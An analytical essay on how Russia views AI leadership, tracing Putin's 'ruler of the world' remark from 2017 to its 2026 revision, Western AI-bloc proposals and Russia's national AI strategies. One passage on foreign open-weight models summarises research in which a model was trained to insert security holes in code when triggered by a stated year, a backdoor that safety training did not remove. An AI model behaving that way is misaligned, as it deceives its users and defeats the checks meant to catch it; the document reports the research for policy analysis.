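# How Russia sees AI leadership and what it could do against a Western AI bloc

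## Western AI blocs and Russia's starting point

Russia has more nuclear warheads than any other country and an economy about a twelfth the size of the American one. It develops its own artificial intelligence, but no Russian system comes near the most capable ones, which come from the United States and China. President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, a claim he revised in November 2026. Over the same years, a number of people in American technology and security circles came to a similar view and concluded that the United States and its allies should win that lead together, hold it, and set the terms on which everyone else gets the technology. Moscow's options against such a plan depend first on how much of it is real.

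Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train at very large cost. Much of the money goes on compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. Compute comes from specialised chips that very few firms make. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey, Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Global AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a country whose compute stays the same for two years ends up with less than a tenth of its original share.

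Governments can exploit this bottleneck through export controls, which limit the sale of listed goods, such as advanced chips, to certain countries. These controls work best when a few firms in friendly countries control the supply. They do little to restrict software that someone has already published, such as open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and adapt. American firms cannot legally sell Nvidia's best chips to Russia, but a programmer in Moscow can download a Chinese open-weight model in an afternoon. It is harder for Russia to get the compute to serve that model to millions of people or to train its successor.

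### The entente proposal

A Western AI bloc would be a group of the United States and its allies that pools chips, models and rules to stay ahead of rivals in AI. The best-known proposal for one is the "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. Most of the essay concerns the good that powerful AI could do for medicine and poor countries, but Amodei was less hopeful about peace and government. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, because it is so useful for propaganda and surveillance, and he concluded that democracies needed to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived.

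The plan is for a coalition of democracies to secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. This would give the coalition a clear advantage, even if only a temporary one. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing number of countries that support its strategy, which he called the carrot. He compared the offer with Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would do better to accept the same bargain, giving up competition with the democracies in exchange for the benefits. If all of this worked, he wrote, the result could be an "eternal 1991".

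In Amodei's essay, 1991 stands for the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won. The Soviet Union also broke up that year, which Putin in 2005 called the greatest geopolitical catastrophe of the century. In Russian eyes, giving up competition in exchange for benefits is roughly what the country did in the 1990s, and Putin has built much of his politics on the promise that it will not happen again. A Russian leadership that took the essay at face value would have little reason to wait until the last stage to respond.

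Twenty months later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* specified the terms of membership. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI, and renounce AI-powered repression at home, while each state kept full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit others that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Russia could in principle join, but its government relies on censorship and surveillance and would first have to change how it rules.

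In the same essay, Amodei estimates that a country as little as three years behind a rival with powerful AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing the US Marines of the Second World War. This is conjecture, and unlike the swordsmen, Russia has nuclear missiles. Much of the disagreement over Russia's position is about whether a few years' lead in AI could ever cancel out a nuclear arsenal.

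Amodei has an interest in tighter controls, because they would hold back the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic competes with. Anthropic has called the existing American controls "incredibly successful" and has attributed the closeness of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in the controls, and the large-scale extraction of know-how from American models. The closeness may also mean that the controls have worked less well than Anthropic claims. The Next Web (2026), reporting on the Stanford index in April, noted that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, while the American lead in model performance was under three percentage points. If the lead over China is this small after years of export controls, a durable lead will be harder to get than the essays suggest, although the gap might have been smaller still without the controls.

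Some critics object to the aim of the entente strategy as well as doubting that it would succeed. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns on AI risk, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control the kind of AI that the race would produce, so even the winner would lose. He also said that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Pentagon, uses the word "entente", while others in private prefer "hegemony" or "crush China". These slogans do not mention Russia. When Russia does come up, it tends to come second to China, as in an interview that Fortune (2026) quoted, where Amodei spoke of defending the United States from "autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia".

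### What governments have done

The US government has tried parts of the idea and dropped some of them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and rationed advanced American chips by tier. The rule came closer than any other measure to Amodei's system of insiders and outsiders, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

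Its successor in spirit is arguably Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed the founding declaration on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became the eighth and ninth signatories (Hudson Institute, 2026). The EU followed in June 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the step as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. By August the declaration had 25 signatories, and a further document on wider access to AI, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think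 tank ITIF.

Like the entente, Pax Silica focuses on AI, is led by the United States and has a growing membership, but it lacks the entente's coercive measures. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described it as a reversal of the Diffusion Rule. Its stated purpose is to give trusted partners access to the full range of American AI technology, and as of March 2026 it imposed no licensing requirements. Its members are not all democracies. Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies, and the Emirates have also worked with China on AI.

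Something closer to a policy of denial followed in November 2026, when ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to act against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and the United Kingdom. The EU did not sign. A report by the Indian news agency PTI, published in Deccan Chronicle as *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), placed the declaration in the context of competition with China.

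No single Western AI bloc exists. Export controls, a supply-chain pact and a declaration on technology transfer overlap, but their memberships differ and none of them pools models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described the situation in July. Washington had just forced OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT 5.6 model, and the EU was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company offered only to selected partners. A European delegation was in the United States to work out what a future technology dialogue should cover and how often the two sides should meet. The US government would have to lead the entente that Anthropic had proposed, but in February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous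 weapons.

Russia's opponents have not united, which leaves gaps it can exploit. But the pieces of a bloc already exist, and a crisis or a breakthrough could bring them together faster than Moscow could respond.

### Russia beside the United States and China

In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund estimated that year's output at about $30.6 trillion for the United States, $19.4 trillion for China and $2.5 trillion for Russia. Adjusted for local prices, Russia's economy is almost three times as large and ranks fourth in the world. The adjusted figure is the better measure of what Russia can spend on soldiers' pay or artillery shells, which it buys in roubles, while the dollar figure is more relevant to imported chips.

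At an investment forum in Moscow, Putin put worldwide investment in AI at $2.75 trillion for 2026 and said it could pass $4 trillion in 2027, the business daily Ведомости reported in *Путин* (2026). The 2026 figure is slightly more than Russia's annual economic output. It must include much more than stakes in AI companies, because the Stanford index's narrower count of private AI investment came to $285.9 billion for the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion for China.

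That narrower count misses much of Russia's AI money, which comes from the state budget and the internal spending of a few large companies. As a rough ceiling, Russia would spend about $24 billion a year, a twelfth of the American sum, if it put the same share of its output into AI as American private investors did. That would be nearly double the recorded Chinese figure, which leaves out large state funds. The comparison therefore overstates Russia's position, but it still suggests that money is only part of the problem. In *Η Ρωσία ονειρεύεται την AI του μέλλοντος*, the Greek journalist Νιάκα (2026) also pointed to restricted access to chips, the departure of specialists, and heavy military spending that competes for the same budget. Moscow meanwhile promotes AI as a remedy for its shortage of workers.

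Stanford HAI's chart of "notable" AI models for 2025 credits the United States with 50, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. Russia does not appear. The research group Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, choosing models for technical advance, historical importance or citations, and may well overlook work in Russian. The chart also covers only selected places, so Russia's absence does not prove that it has no models on the list. Still, the seven places shown account for nearly all of the list's 95 models, and no Russian organisation is among the 20 most productive developers of 2025, a ranking that includes developers with only one model.

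Countries outside the top two do better on broader indexes. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which combines measures such as research, talent and investment, gave the United States 78.6 points, China 36.95 and third-placed India 21.59, according to The Hitavada's *India* (2025). Tortoise Media, a British outlet, ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in its 2024 Global AI Index, behind India and Brazil. Russia does well on one physical measure, the number of data centres. Stanford HAI groups it with Canada, Australia and Brazil on this measure, far below the United States, which has 5,427. However, the number of data centres is a poor guide to how many AI chips they contain.

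Russia is weak in AI by these figures, but it is not unusual. France and Britain had one notable model each, and India, third in the world on the Stanford index, is missing from the chart, as Russia is. Almost every state is now a customer of American or Chinese developers. European governments can press Washington and American companies for access, and India can improve its access by signing a declaration. Russia cannot do either because it is under sanctions and at war with a country that the West arms, so it has to build, smuggle or download anything near the frontier, or turn to China for it.

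A small number of institutions make those choices. The presidency issues the national AI strategy by decree and sets the targets. Sber, the country's largest bank and majority-owned by the state, develops the GigaChat models and hosts the annual conference where Putin tends to talk about AI. Yandex runs the dominant Russian search engine and builds its own language models; its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to local investors in 2024. The defence ministry uses AI in Ukraine, mainly in drones. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, makes Russia's nuclear warheads, builds power stations at home and abroad, and operates data centres, including one next to the Kalinin nuclear plant.

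Nuclear warheads are the only measure in this comparison on which Russia leads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had about 5,460, counting retired ones, against some 5,180 for the United States and 600 for China. No other country has both so little chance of reaching the AI frontier and so much power to destroy the countries already there.

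## Putin's "ruler of the world" claim, 2017 to 2026

How much Russia would risk to stop a Western AI bloc depends partly on how much its leaders value a lead in AI. The best public evidence of this is Putin's "ruler of the world" sentence from 2017, which he has returned to several times since. Western writers usually quote it alone, as a declaration of intent, but it reads differently in context.

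### The Yaroslavl lesson

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin gave an "open lesson" on careers by video link from the Yaroslavl region to an expected audience of more than a million schoolchildren. The pupils watched films about telemedicine, nuclear icebreakers and a launch centre for super-heavy rockets, and Putin urged them to choose a profession early.

The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) gives only Putin's opening remarks, which don't mention AI or ruling the world. The Russian state broadcaster RT and the Associated Press reported the "ruler of the world" claim in their coverage of what he went on to tell the pupils. He was probably speaking off the cuff, but he repeated the idea two years later.

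According to RT, Putin called AI the future of all humankind and said it brought colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," he said. The Associated Press reported that he went on to call it "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position" and said that if Russia led, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it already shared its nuclear technology. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side that lost its drones to the enemy would have no choice but to surrender.

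The Russian word translated as "ruler" is *vlastelin*, a grand and slightly archaic word that Russians know from the title of *The Lord of the Rings*. It suits a talk to children better than a statement of doctrine, and nobody would use it in a strategy document.

### Ambition, warning or recruitment

Outside Russia, most people took the sentence as a statement of ambition. Three days later, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between nations for AI superiority was, in his opinion, the most likely cause of a third world war. Nearly nine years after Putin spoke, *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), on the technology site TechRadar, still presented the line as an outlook on geopolitical dominance.

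The rest of what Putin told the pupils fits poorly with a bid for world rule. He said in his opening remarks that some countries had far larger populations than Russia and much more effective technology, and he later said that a monopoly would be undesirable and that he would share the technology. He also did little at the time that looks like such a bid. Russia had no national AI strategy until October 2019, whereas China's government had published a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

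The promise to share may offer less than it appears to, though, because Russia does not give its nuclear technology away. Rosatom builds reactors abroad, often with Russian state loans, and then supplies fuel and services for decades. At Akkuyu in Turkey, it also owns the plant. The customer gets electricity but would find it very hard to change suppliers. If that was Putin's model for AI, his ambition was more ordinary than ruling the world. Seven years later, Amodei made much the same comparison with Atoms for Peace, in which the leader also shares the technology and sets the terms.

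The remark makes much more sense as a warning about other people's dominance. In the Russian, Putin goes straight from the sentence about the ruler of the world to the wish that this monopoly should not end up in anyone's hands in particular. He repeated the claim at a meeting on AI in May 2019, this time saying that whoever secured a monopoly in AI would become ruler of the world.

The two versions differ because a leader may be only a few months ahead, while a monopolist has something that nobody else has. A state with sole control of a decisive technology could, almost by definition, dictate to the rest, but it is very doubtful that a state with a six-month lead could. Putin moved between the two claims without noting the change. Someone who quotes the 2017 sentence as his settled view is quoting the less defensible claim, and the one he dropped first.

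The occasion also suggests that Putin made the claim partly to attract teenagers to engineering. Companies at the event were signing their first contracts with students. In his opening remarks, Putin talked at length about competition. He said he meant competitors and not "enemies of every stripe", since it was no time for sad things. Russia had lasted more than a thousand years, he said, thanks to an internal "nuclear reactor", which he linked to the "passionarity" of Lev Gumilev, a Soviet historian who believed that surges of collective energy drive the rise of peoples. But because its rivals were large and well run, he said, Russia needed qualitatively new advances "to maintain our sovereignty".

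However, the fields Putin recommended in his prepared text were space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science. If he was recruiting for AI in particular, he decided to do so late. Still, when he discussed AI over the next nine years, he returned to the prepared text's themes of rivals who are ahead and sovereignty at stake, not to world rule.

Putin's remark about drones was the only time in 2017 that he explained how a lead in AI would give a country power over others. In his account, one side's machines defeat the other's, and the losing side surrenders because people cannot fight machines. It is odd that he left out nuclear weapons, which Russia relies on heavily and could still threaten to use after losing its drones. He also left out infantry. Russia and Ukraine have destroyed enormous numbers of each other's drones since 2022, and neither has surrendered.

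### The monopolist gets a name

In 2017 Putin warned against "someone" gaining a monopoly on AI, and on 24 November 2023, at AI Journey, Sber's annual conference in Moscow, he named the West. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Putin to Boost AI Work in Russia to Fight 'Dangerous' Western Monopoly* presented the speech to readers abroad as both an attack on the West and a spending plan. Under a new strategy, Russia was to spend more on supercomputers and education, with a focus on generative AI and large language models. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* noted that American firms such as Google and OpenAI dominated that field.

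Between 2017 and 2023, Russia invaded Ukraine, many Western technology firms then left Russia, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. Putin's complaint also changed. In 2017 he warned of a monopolist who could win a war without soldiers. In 2023 he objected that Western search engines and generative models worked selectively and sometimes ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture, and he called a foreign monopoly of such systems in Russia unacceptable and dangerous. The later complaint is about foreign control of the systems Russians use to get information, and it could be true even if no AI model ever gave anyone a military advantage.

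By the 2025 conference, Putin had largely stopped talking about monopoly and was talking about dependence instead. "We cannot permit a critical dependence on systems controlled by others," he said (Sputnik, *Russia Cannot Be Dependent on Foreign AI Networks*, 2025). He called this a matter of state, technological and even "value-based" sovereignty. He also said that entire countries, not only the largest companies, were competing to have their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products (TASS, *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*). Before the speech he toured an exhibition with Sber's humanoid robot, assistants based on its GigaChat model and Yandex's Alice AI, according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. He also promised more nuclear power for computing,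 and a new government task force was to manage the effort.

Avoiding dependence is much easier than leading. A country can do it with a model two years behind the best, as long as the model does useful work and nobody abroad can take it away. This is a sensible goal for a country in Russia's position, and the government can also claim to have met it.

At the Eurasian Economic Forum in Astana in 2026, Putin still described states and large international companies as competing for leadership in AI, according to Samaa TV's *Putin sees AI as key battleground for global economic leadership*. In Shenzhen on 19 November, after a meeting with Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, he went further and said that Russia had a global advantage in AI, RT reported. He probably meant energy. The broadcaster Moscow 24 reported the same day that Putin had said Russia had the electricity for AI and had pointed to its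 world-class reserves of oil, gas and coal. An energy advantage is useful, but it is not the kind of AI advantage Putin meant in 2017.

### Two reports of one speech

On 26 November 2026, a week after Shenzhen, Putin spoke at AI Journey again, alongside Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. He brought up his 2017 "ruler of the world" claim himself, and Russian outlets gave opposite accounts of his remarks.

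The business news outlet RBC ran the headline that Putin had revised his words about the "ruler of the world". It reported that he used to say a monopoly in AI would make its holder master of the world, but now said the situation had changed fundamentally. He said even the newest models did not guarantee superiority, which required people and autonomous systems to work together. The news site Infox ran the headline that the leading country in AI would become ruler of the world. According to Infox, Putin warned that countries leading in AI would be masters of the world and reminded the audience, "I said this ten years ago."

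The two accounts are probably compatible, since a speaker revising an old claim first has to state it. Most likely, Putin recalled the sentence, noted that he had said it about ten years before (it was a little over nine), and then explained what had changed since. Infox published its short item at 18:43, less than half an hour after the first agency reports from the hall, and included only the recollection. If Putin had simply reaffirmed the claim, it would be much harder to explain where RBC got the statement that the newest models do not guarantee superiority. Only the official transcript can settle the exact wording, but the evidence better supports the reading that he revised the claim.

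Even the Infox version, if its paraphrase is faithful, is softer than Putin's 2017 claim, because it refers to "countries" as rulers of the world rather than a single ruler.

Headlines from that evening generally deserve caution. The state news agency RIA Novosti reported in its headline that AI could become an even more powerful *weapon* in human hands. In the article itself, Putin calls AI a more powerful *tool*, for creating as well as for doing harm, including in the military sphere. The Russian words *oruzhie* (weapon) and *orudie* (tool) differ by one letter.

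Putin told the conference that things had changed because AI had reached a qualitatively different level of autonomy. According to RIA Novosti's report of the speech, he said foundation models that had only answered questions a couple of years earlier were becoming the "brain" of agents, which plan work, operate other devices, and check and correct their own mistakes. If most of the value now comes from agents at work in factories, ministries and army units, then a country's position depends on how many of them it uses and how well people work with them. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) summarised the resulting goal as bringing AI into all areas of the economy and of people's lives. Putin also proposed updating the national strategy, with a horizon of 2036.

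### The button and foreign values

In the same speech, Putin said that Russia must not end up in a situation where someone outside "presses a button and everything stops working". He said it would be no less dangerous if outsiders covertly used a program in their own interests. The business daily Kommersant quoted his explanation that at a certain moment "our partners simply left", and Russian enterprises found themselves in a difficult position.

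He was referring to 2022, when Microsoft, Oracle and SAP, whose software ran much of Russian business, suspended sales in the first weeks of the war. Visa and Mastercard left too, and their exit probably did more than any other to persuade Moscow that foreign companies can cut Russia off and that a country can prepare for it. After the first sanctions in 2014, Russia had moved the processing of domestic card payments to a national system. When the two companies pulled out, their Russian-issued cards stopped working abroad but still worked in Russian shops.

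How far the argument applies to AI depends on how a country gets its models. If a Russian hospital uses a model over the internet, the company that runs it can cut off access immediately. The developer cannot cut off an open-weight model that the hospital has downloaded to its own servers, though it can stop releasing new versions. For downloaded models, covert use is a stronger worry than losing access. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Nobody has shown that any widely used open-weight model contains a backdoor of this kind, but a security service could reasonably ask whether one does.

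American companies such as OpenAI do not officially offer their models in Russia, so they have no service there to shut off. The foreign models that Russians can most easily build on are Chinese. Putin's argument therefore also applies to China, a friendly supplier, which is an awkward consequence he did not spell out.

Putin argued that a model trained on foreign values "imperceptibly" suggests them to millions of people and shapes how they think. He asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material so that developers could train models on Russian values. He also said that Russia itself must control the safety, quality and behaviour of its sovereign models.

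There is some evidence for this. In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared a language model's answers to international opinion surveys with the answers of people in many countries. The model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not reliably bring the answers closer to what Russians think. Models could plausibly influence users' opinions too. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media was good for society, some of them with an AI assistant that quietly favoured one side. The texts of those who used the assistant leaned towards its side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

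But these findings apply to any slanted model, including one that Sber trains to suit the government. The experiment also covered only one topic in one sitting, so it is weak evidence about the effects of years of use by people who have other sources. The evidence does support the claim that whoever tunes a popular model has some influence over its users. Putin concluded that in Russia this should be someone answerable to Moscow.

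The third danger he raised, cyberattacks carried out with AI, was newer. According to RBC, he recalled the "black October" when he spoke about regulating AI. He meant October 2026, which security specialists have called black because of a surge in such attacks, not the fighting in Moscow in October 1993 that is known by the same name. He concluded that people should keep control over what AI agents do and that the state should protect critical infrastructure, but without excessive prohibitions. Here too, the worry is about what others could do to Russia, and it doesn't depend on a single country holding a monopoly on AI.

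### A changed belief or an excuse

Once Russia could no longer lead in AI, Putin may have stopped believing that whichever country led would rule the world. But when a leader in Moscow makes light of a technology that his rivals have and he lacks, his remarks reveal little about what he thinks. In September 1946 Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide the outcome of a war. At the time he was spending enormous sums to get the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its first one three years later.

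Other things Putin said that month support the suspicion. He had claimed a global advantage only a week before. In the same speech on 26 November he warned of the risks of falling behind in new technologies, as Izvestia reported, and said that Russia would continue to bet on its own sovereign foundation models (RT). He also said that AI demands huge investment without guaranteed long-term commercial success, and he called electricity the bottleneck, according to Moscow 24. Both points are convenient for him, because Russia lacks money but, he says, has electricity. The audience also mattered, since Sber was the host and its engineers would not have welcomed being told that only the frontier counts.

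One reason to think Putin really changed his mind is that the new claim is more plausible than the old one. Two countries have led in AI for years, their best models are close in ability, and neither country rules the world. The Russian leadership has seen daily in Ukraine what autonomous machines can and cannot do without soldiers, and the formula of people and autonomous systems working together could have come from any officer's report from the front. It is far from the 2017 picture, in which the side that loses its drones gives up.

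The idea is not confined to countries that are behind. The American political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that past industrial revolutions shifted power more towards countries that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economies than towards those that monopolised its most advanced sectors. On his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who carried machine-building methods from one industry to the next, while Germany's lead in chemistry counted for less. Putin's emphasis on adoption is a short version of this argument, which would be respectable in Washington.

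Russia's bet on sovereign models is consistent with a belief that frontier models are no longer decisive, since a country that believes this may still want its own models for the same reason it wants its own payment system. A Russian crash programme to catch up with the frontier, on something like the scale of Stalin's bomb project, would contradict that belief, but no sign of one has appeared. Its absence may not reflect Putin's views, however, because Russia could hardly afford such a programme whatever he believed.

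Russia's behaviour therefore does not clearly favour either account, and a speech at a bank's conference is weak evidence of what Putin privately believes. On balance, his revised claim looks convenient for Russia and also largely right. Its timing owes a good deal to Russia being behind, since a leader whose country was ahead would have had little reason to look for the limits of being ahead. Its content owes more to the war and to AI agents than to Russia's position. It would be a mistake to dismiss the revision as face-saving, and a bigger mistake to conclude that Putin has stopped caring about AI.

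Putin's main fear has changed little since Yaroslavl. He still treats AI in someone else's hands as a threat to Russia's sovereignty, but he has become more specific about the harm. If that is what he believes, the announcement of a stronger American model should alarm Moscow less than a Western ability to shut down, corrupt or secretly steer the systems Russia runs on. The old belief that one winner takes everything would justify desperate measures, possibly including nuclear threats, before a rival won. The revised belief gives Russia a reason to use the time to make sure the West cannot interfere with those systems.

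## Russia's national AI strategies since 2019

In his decrees on AI strategy, Putin tells the state what to do about the worries he raises in speeches. Ministries have to turn the strategy into budgets and report on it every year. Putin approved the first strategy in 2019, changed much of it in 2024 and proposed another update in November 2026. Over those seven years the main aim moved from joining the world's leaders in AI, to managing without them, to getting Russians to use AI everywhere. The 2019 text already contained all three aims, so mostly the emphasis has changed.

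### 2019: joining the leaders

Putin approved the national AI strategy by Decree No. 490 on 10 October 2019, after Sber had prepared much of the draft. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a full English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The strategy describes itself as a necessary condition for Russia to join the group of world leaders in AI, and so for its technological independence.

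Russia's 2019 National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence said the country had a good chance of becoming a leader in AI. It cited strong schooling in mathematics and physics, regular first places in international student Olympiads, a top-ten position in scientific publications, and Russian search engines and social networks that led the home market. It did not claim any advantage in chips or capital. It also complained that a few leading players were raising barriers to keep everyone else out, which is Putin's argument about monopoly. One of its binding principles was technological sovereignty, to be reached mainly by using domestic AI.

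Most of the strategy's goals for 2024 were vague, such as a "significant increase" in scientific articles and in the number of specialists. A bolder goal, and one that was easy to check, was for Russia to have microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as the best foreign ones by 2024. Russia missed it, and TSMC stopped making the most advanced Russian-designed processors after the invasion of Ukraine. The ambitious basic research programme included artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can solve as wide a range of problems as a person can, and suggested simulating how a bee swarm or an ant hill makes decisions. The strategy does not mention large language models, which soon came to dominate the field, or weapons, although national security is among its general goals.

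A government commission on digital development was responsible for the strategy. An association of companies, the AI Alliance, was to coordinate business. Sber, Yandex, Gazprom Neft, the internet company Mail.ru, the mobile operator MTS and the state investment fund RDIF formed it in November 2019.

An analysis by CSET (2019) criticised the strategy for its lack of concrete deadlines, budget and enforcement, and noted that outsiders could not tell who led the commission or to whom it reported. This was accurate about the text but slightly unfair, because Russian strategies often leave the figures to later documents, and the decree did order the government to fund the work and write an action plan with target values. According to *National strategy*, a page from the government's AI portal, the state budget gave about 24 billion roubles to a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence".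 That was about $330 million at 2021 exchange rates, a small sum for a country that wanted to join the leaders in AI.

### The 2024 revision and its numbers

The strategy required an update every three years, so the first was due in 2022, but Putin did not sign it until 15 February 2024, as Decree No. 124. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, Western governments had cut off its supply of advanced chips, and ChatGPT had changed what most people meant by AI. The updated strategy defined "large generative models" (DataGuidance, *Russia*). The decree gave the government until 1 July 2024 to make AI part of a planned national project on the data economy. *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (Werner, 2024) lists this deadline among the main changes.

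The revision was about 40 pages long and much less confident in tone. TASS quoted a passage that attributed new difficulties to "unilateral restrictive measures" by unfriendly countries. The difficulties listed were a lack of data-processing capacity, too few domestic AI products, and a shortage of skilled people and innovative research. In 2019 foreign competitors had been raising barriers in a market that Russia hoped to enter, whereas by 2024 unfriendly states were denying it the technology.

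This time the strategy had numbers, with 2022 as the baseline for 2030:

| Measure | 2022 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of supercomputers used for AI | 0.073 exaflops | at least 1 exaflop |
| University graduates in AI, per year | 3,000 | 15,500 |
| AI development services sold, per year | 12 billion roubles | 60 billion roubles |
| Spending on AI by organisations, per year | about 120 billion roubles | 850 billion roubles |
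| Added GDP from AI | 0.2 trillion roubles | 11.2 trillion roubles |
| Priority industries highly ready to adopt AI | 12% | 95% |
| Citizens who trust AI | 55% | 80% |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Russia's target is a fourteenfold increase in compute over eight years. At the pace Stanford HAI measured, 3.3-fold a year, global AI compute grew more than a hundredfold between 2022 and 2026 alone. The two figures count different things, so the comparison is rough, but Russia could meet its target in full and still see its share of the world's compute fall sharply.

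The money targets look larger than they are. AzerNews, an Azerbaijani outlet, converted the 850 billion roubles to $9.3 billion and the 11.2 trillion to about $122 billion, roughly a twentieth of Russia's annual output. But the office of Dmitry Chernyshenko, then the deputy prime minister responsible, described the larger sum as a cumulative total by 2030 that assumed maximum investment, according to *Russia's GDP to receive over $114.4 bln*. The spending target is in current roubles, so inflation makes it easier to meet, and Russian prices rose by about a quarter between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025.

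Officials who want to report success can also choose among several baselines, depending on how they define the AI market. In September 2023 the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, put the Russian AI market of 2022 at almost 650 billion roubles, according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*. That is over fifty times the 12 billion roubles that the decree gives for AI services in the same year. Both figures may be correct, because a market can include every product with some AI in it.

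AzerNews described the 95% target as introducing AI in 95% of organisations. The decree's measure is weaker, because it counts priority industries that score high on an index of readiness to adopt AI, and an industry can be ready without having adopted much.

Chernyshenko signalled the next change of emphasis in 2024, as the first round of state-supported AI centres was ending. He told researchers that the president wanted Russia to lead "not only in AI creation but also in its widespread application", HSE University reported.

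### Putting the presidency in charge

On 19 November 2025, at Sber's AI Journey conference, Putin ordered the government and his own administration to set up a headquarters to run AI policy. According to *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), a summary by the Russian law firm KKMP, he gave the order because the government's existing analytical centre, formally under the digital ministry, lacked the administrative weight to manage the industry. The new body was to set tasks, make sure others carried them out, and check the results.

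Bryanski (2025), in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, reported for Reuters that Putin wanted a task force to coordinate work on homegrown generative models. His wider instructions were mostly about adoption. He wanted AI products, including assistants and agents, in all key industries by 2030, and a national plan for generative AI, broken down by industry and region. He also wanted the speed of adoption to become the most important indicator in the yearly ranking of regions on digital progress. Slides on the banking-security site ib-bank.ru show that formal presidential instructions followed on 3 January 2026.

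The Kremlin meeting of 10 April 2026 brought together officials and the heads of Russian technology companies. Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) reports that the main topics were faster adoption and a sustainable domestic technological base. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI*, citing the Kremlin press service, emphasises defence and reports Putin's demand that Russian developers carry out the whole cycle of building and training foundation models themselves. GMT8 Press' *Putin announced the establishment of a committee* (2026), citing the president's website, also lists defence and security among the fields Putin said AI was changing. The 2019 strategy had left out weapons, but by 2026 Russian policy treated foreign models as a military risk.

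According to www1.ru, Dmitry Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin lead the new headquarters. Grigorenko is the deputy prime minister who took over digital policy in 2024, and Oreshkin, a former economy minister, is deputy head of the presidential administration. Neither is a technologist, but they are useful to Putin because together they can give orders to ministries, regions and state companies, which the analytical centre could not.

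### The update to 2036

In the 26 November 2026 speech in which he revised his "ruler of the world" claim, Putin proposed the latest version of the strategy, which would run to 2036. It was to follow his new formula of people and autonomous systems working together. He also asked for a national action plan and wanted management, production and social services rebuilt to suit the formula, as Балакирев (2026) reported in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года* on the state news site Vesti. Two days earlier, Vesti had reported that a national plan for adopting AI was ready.

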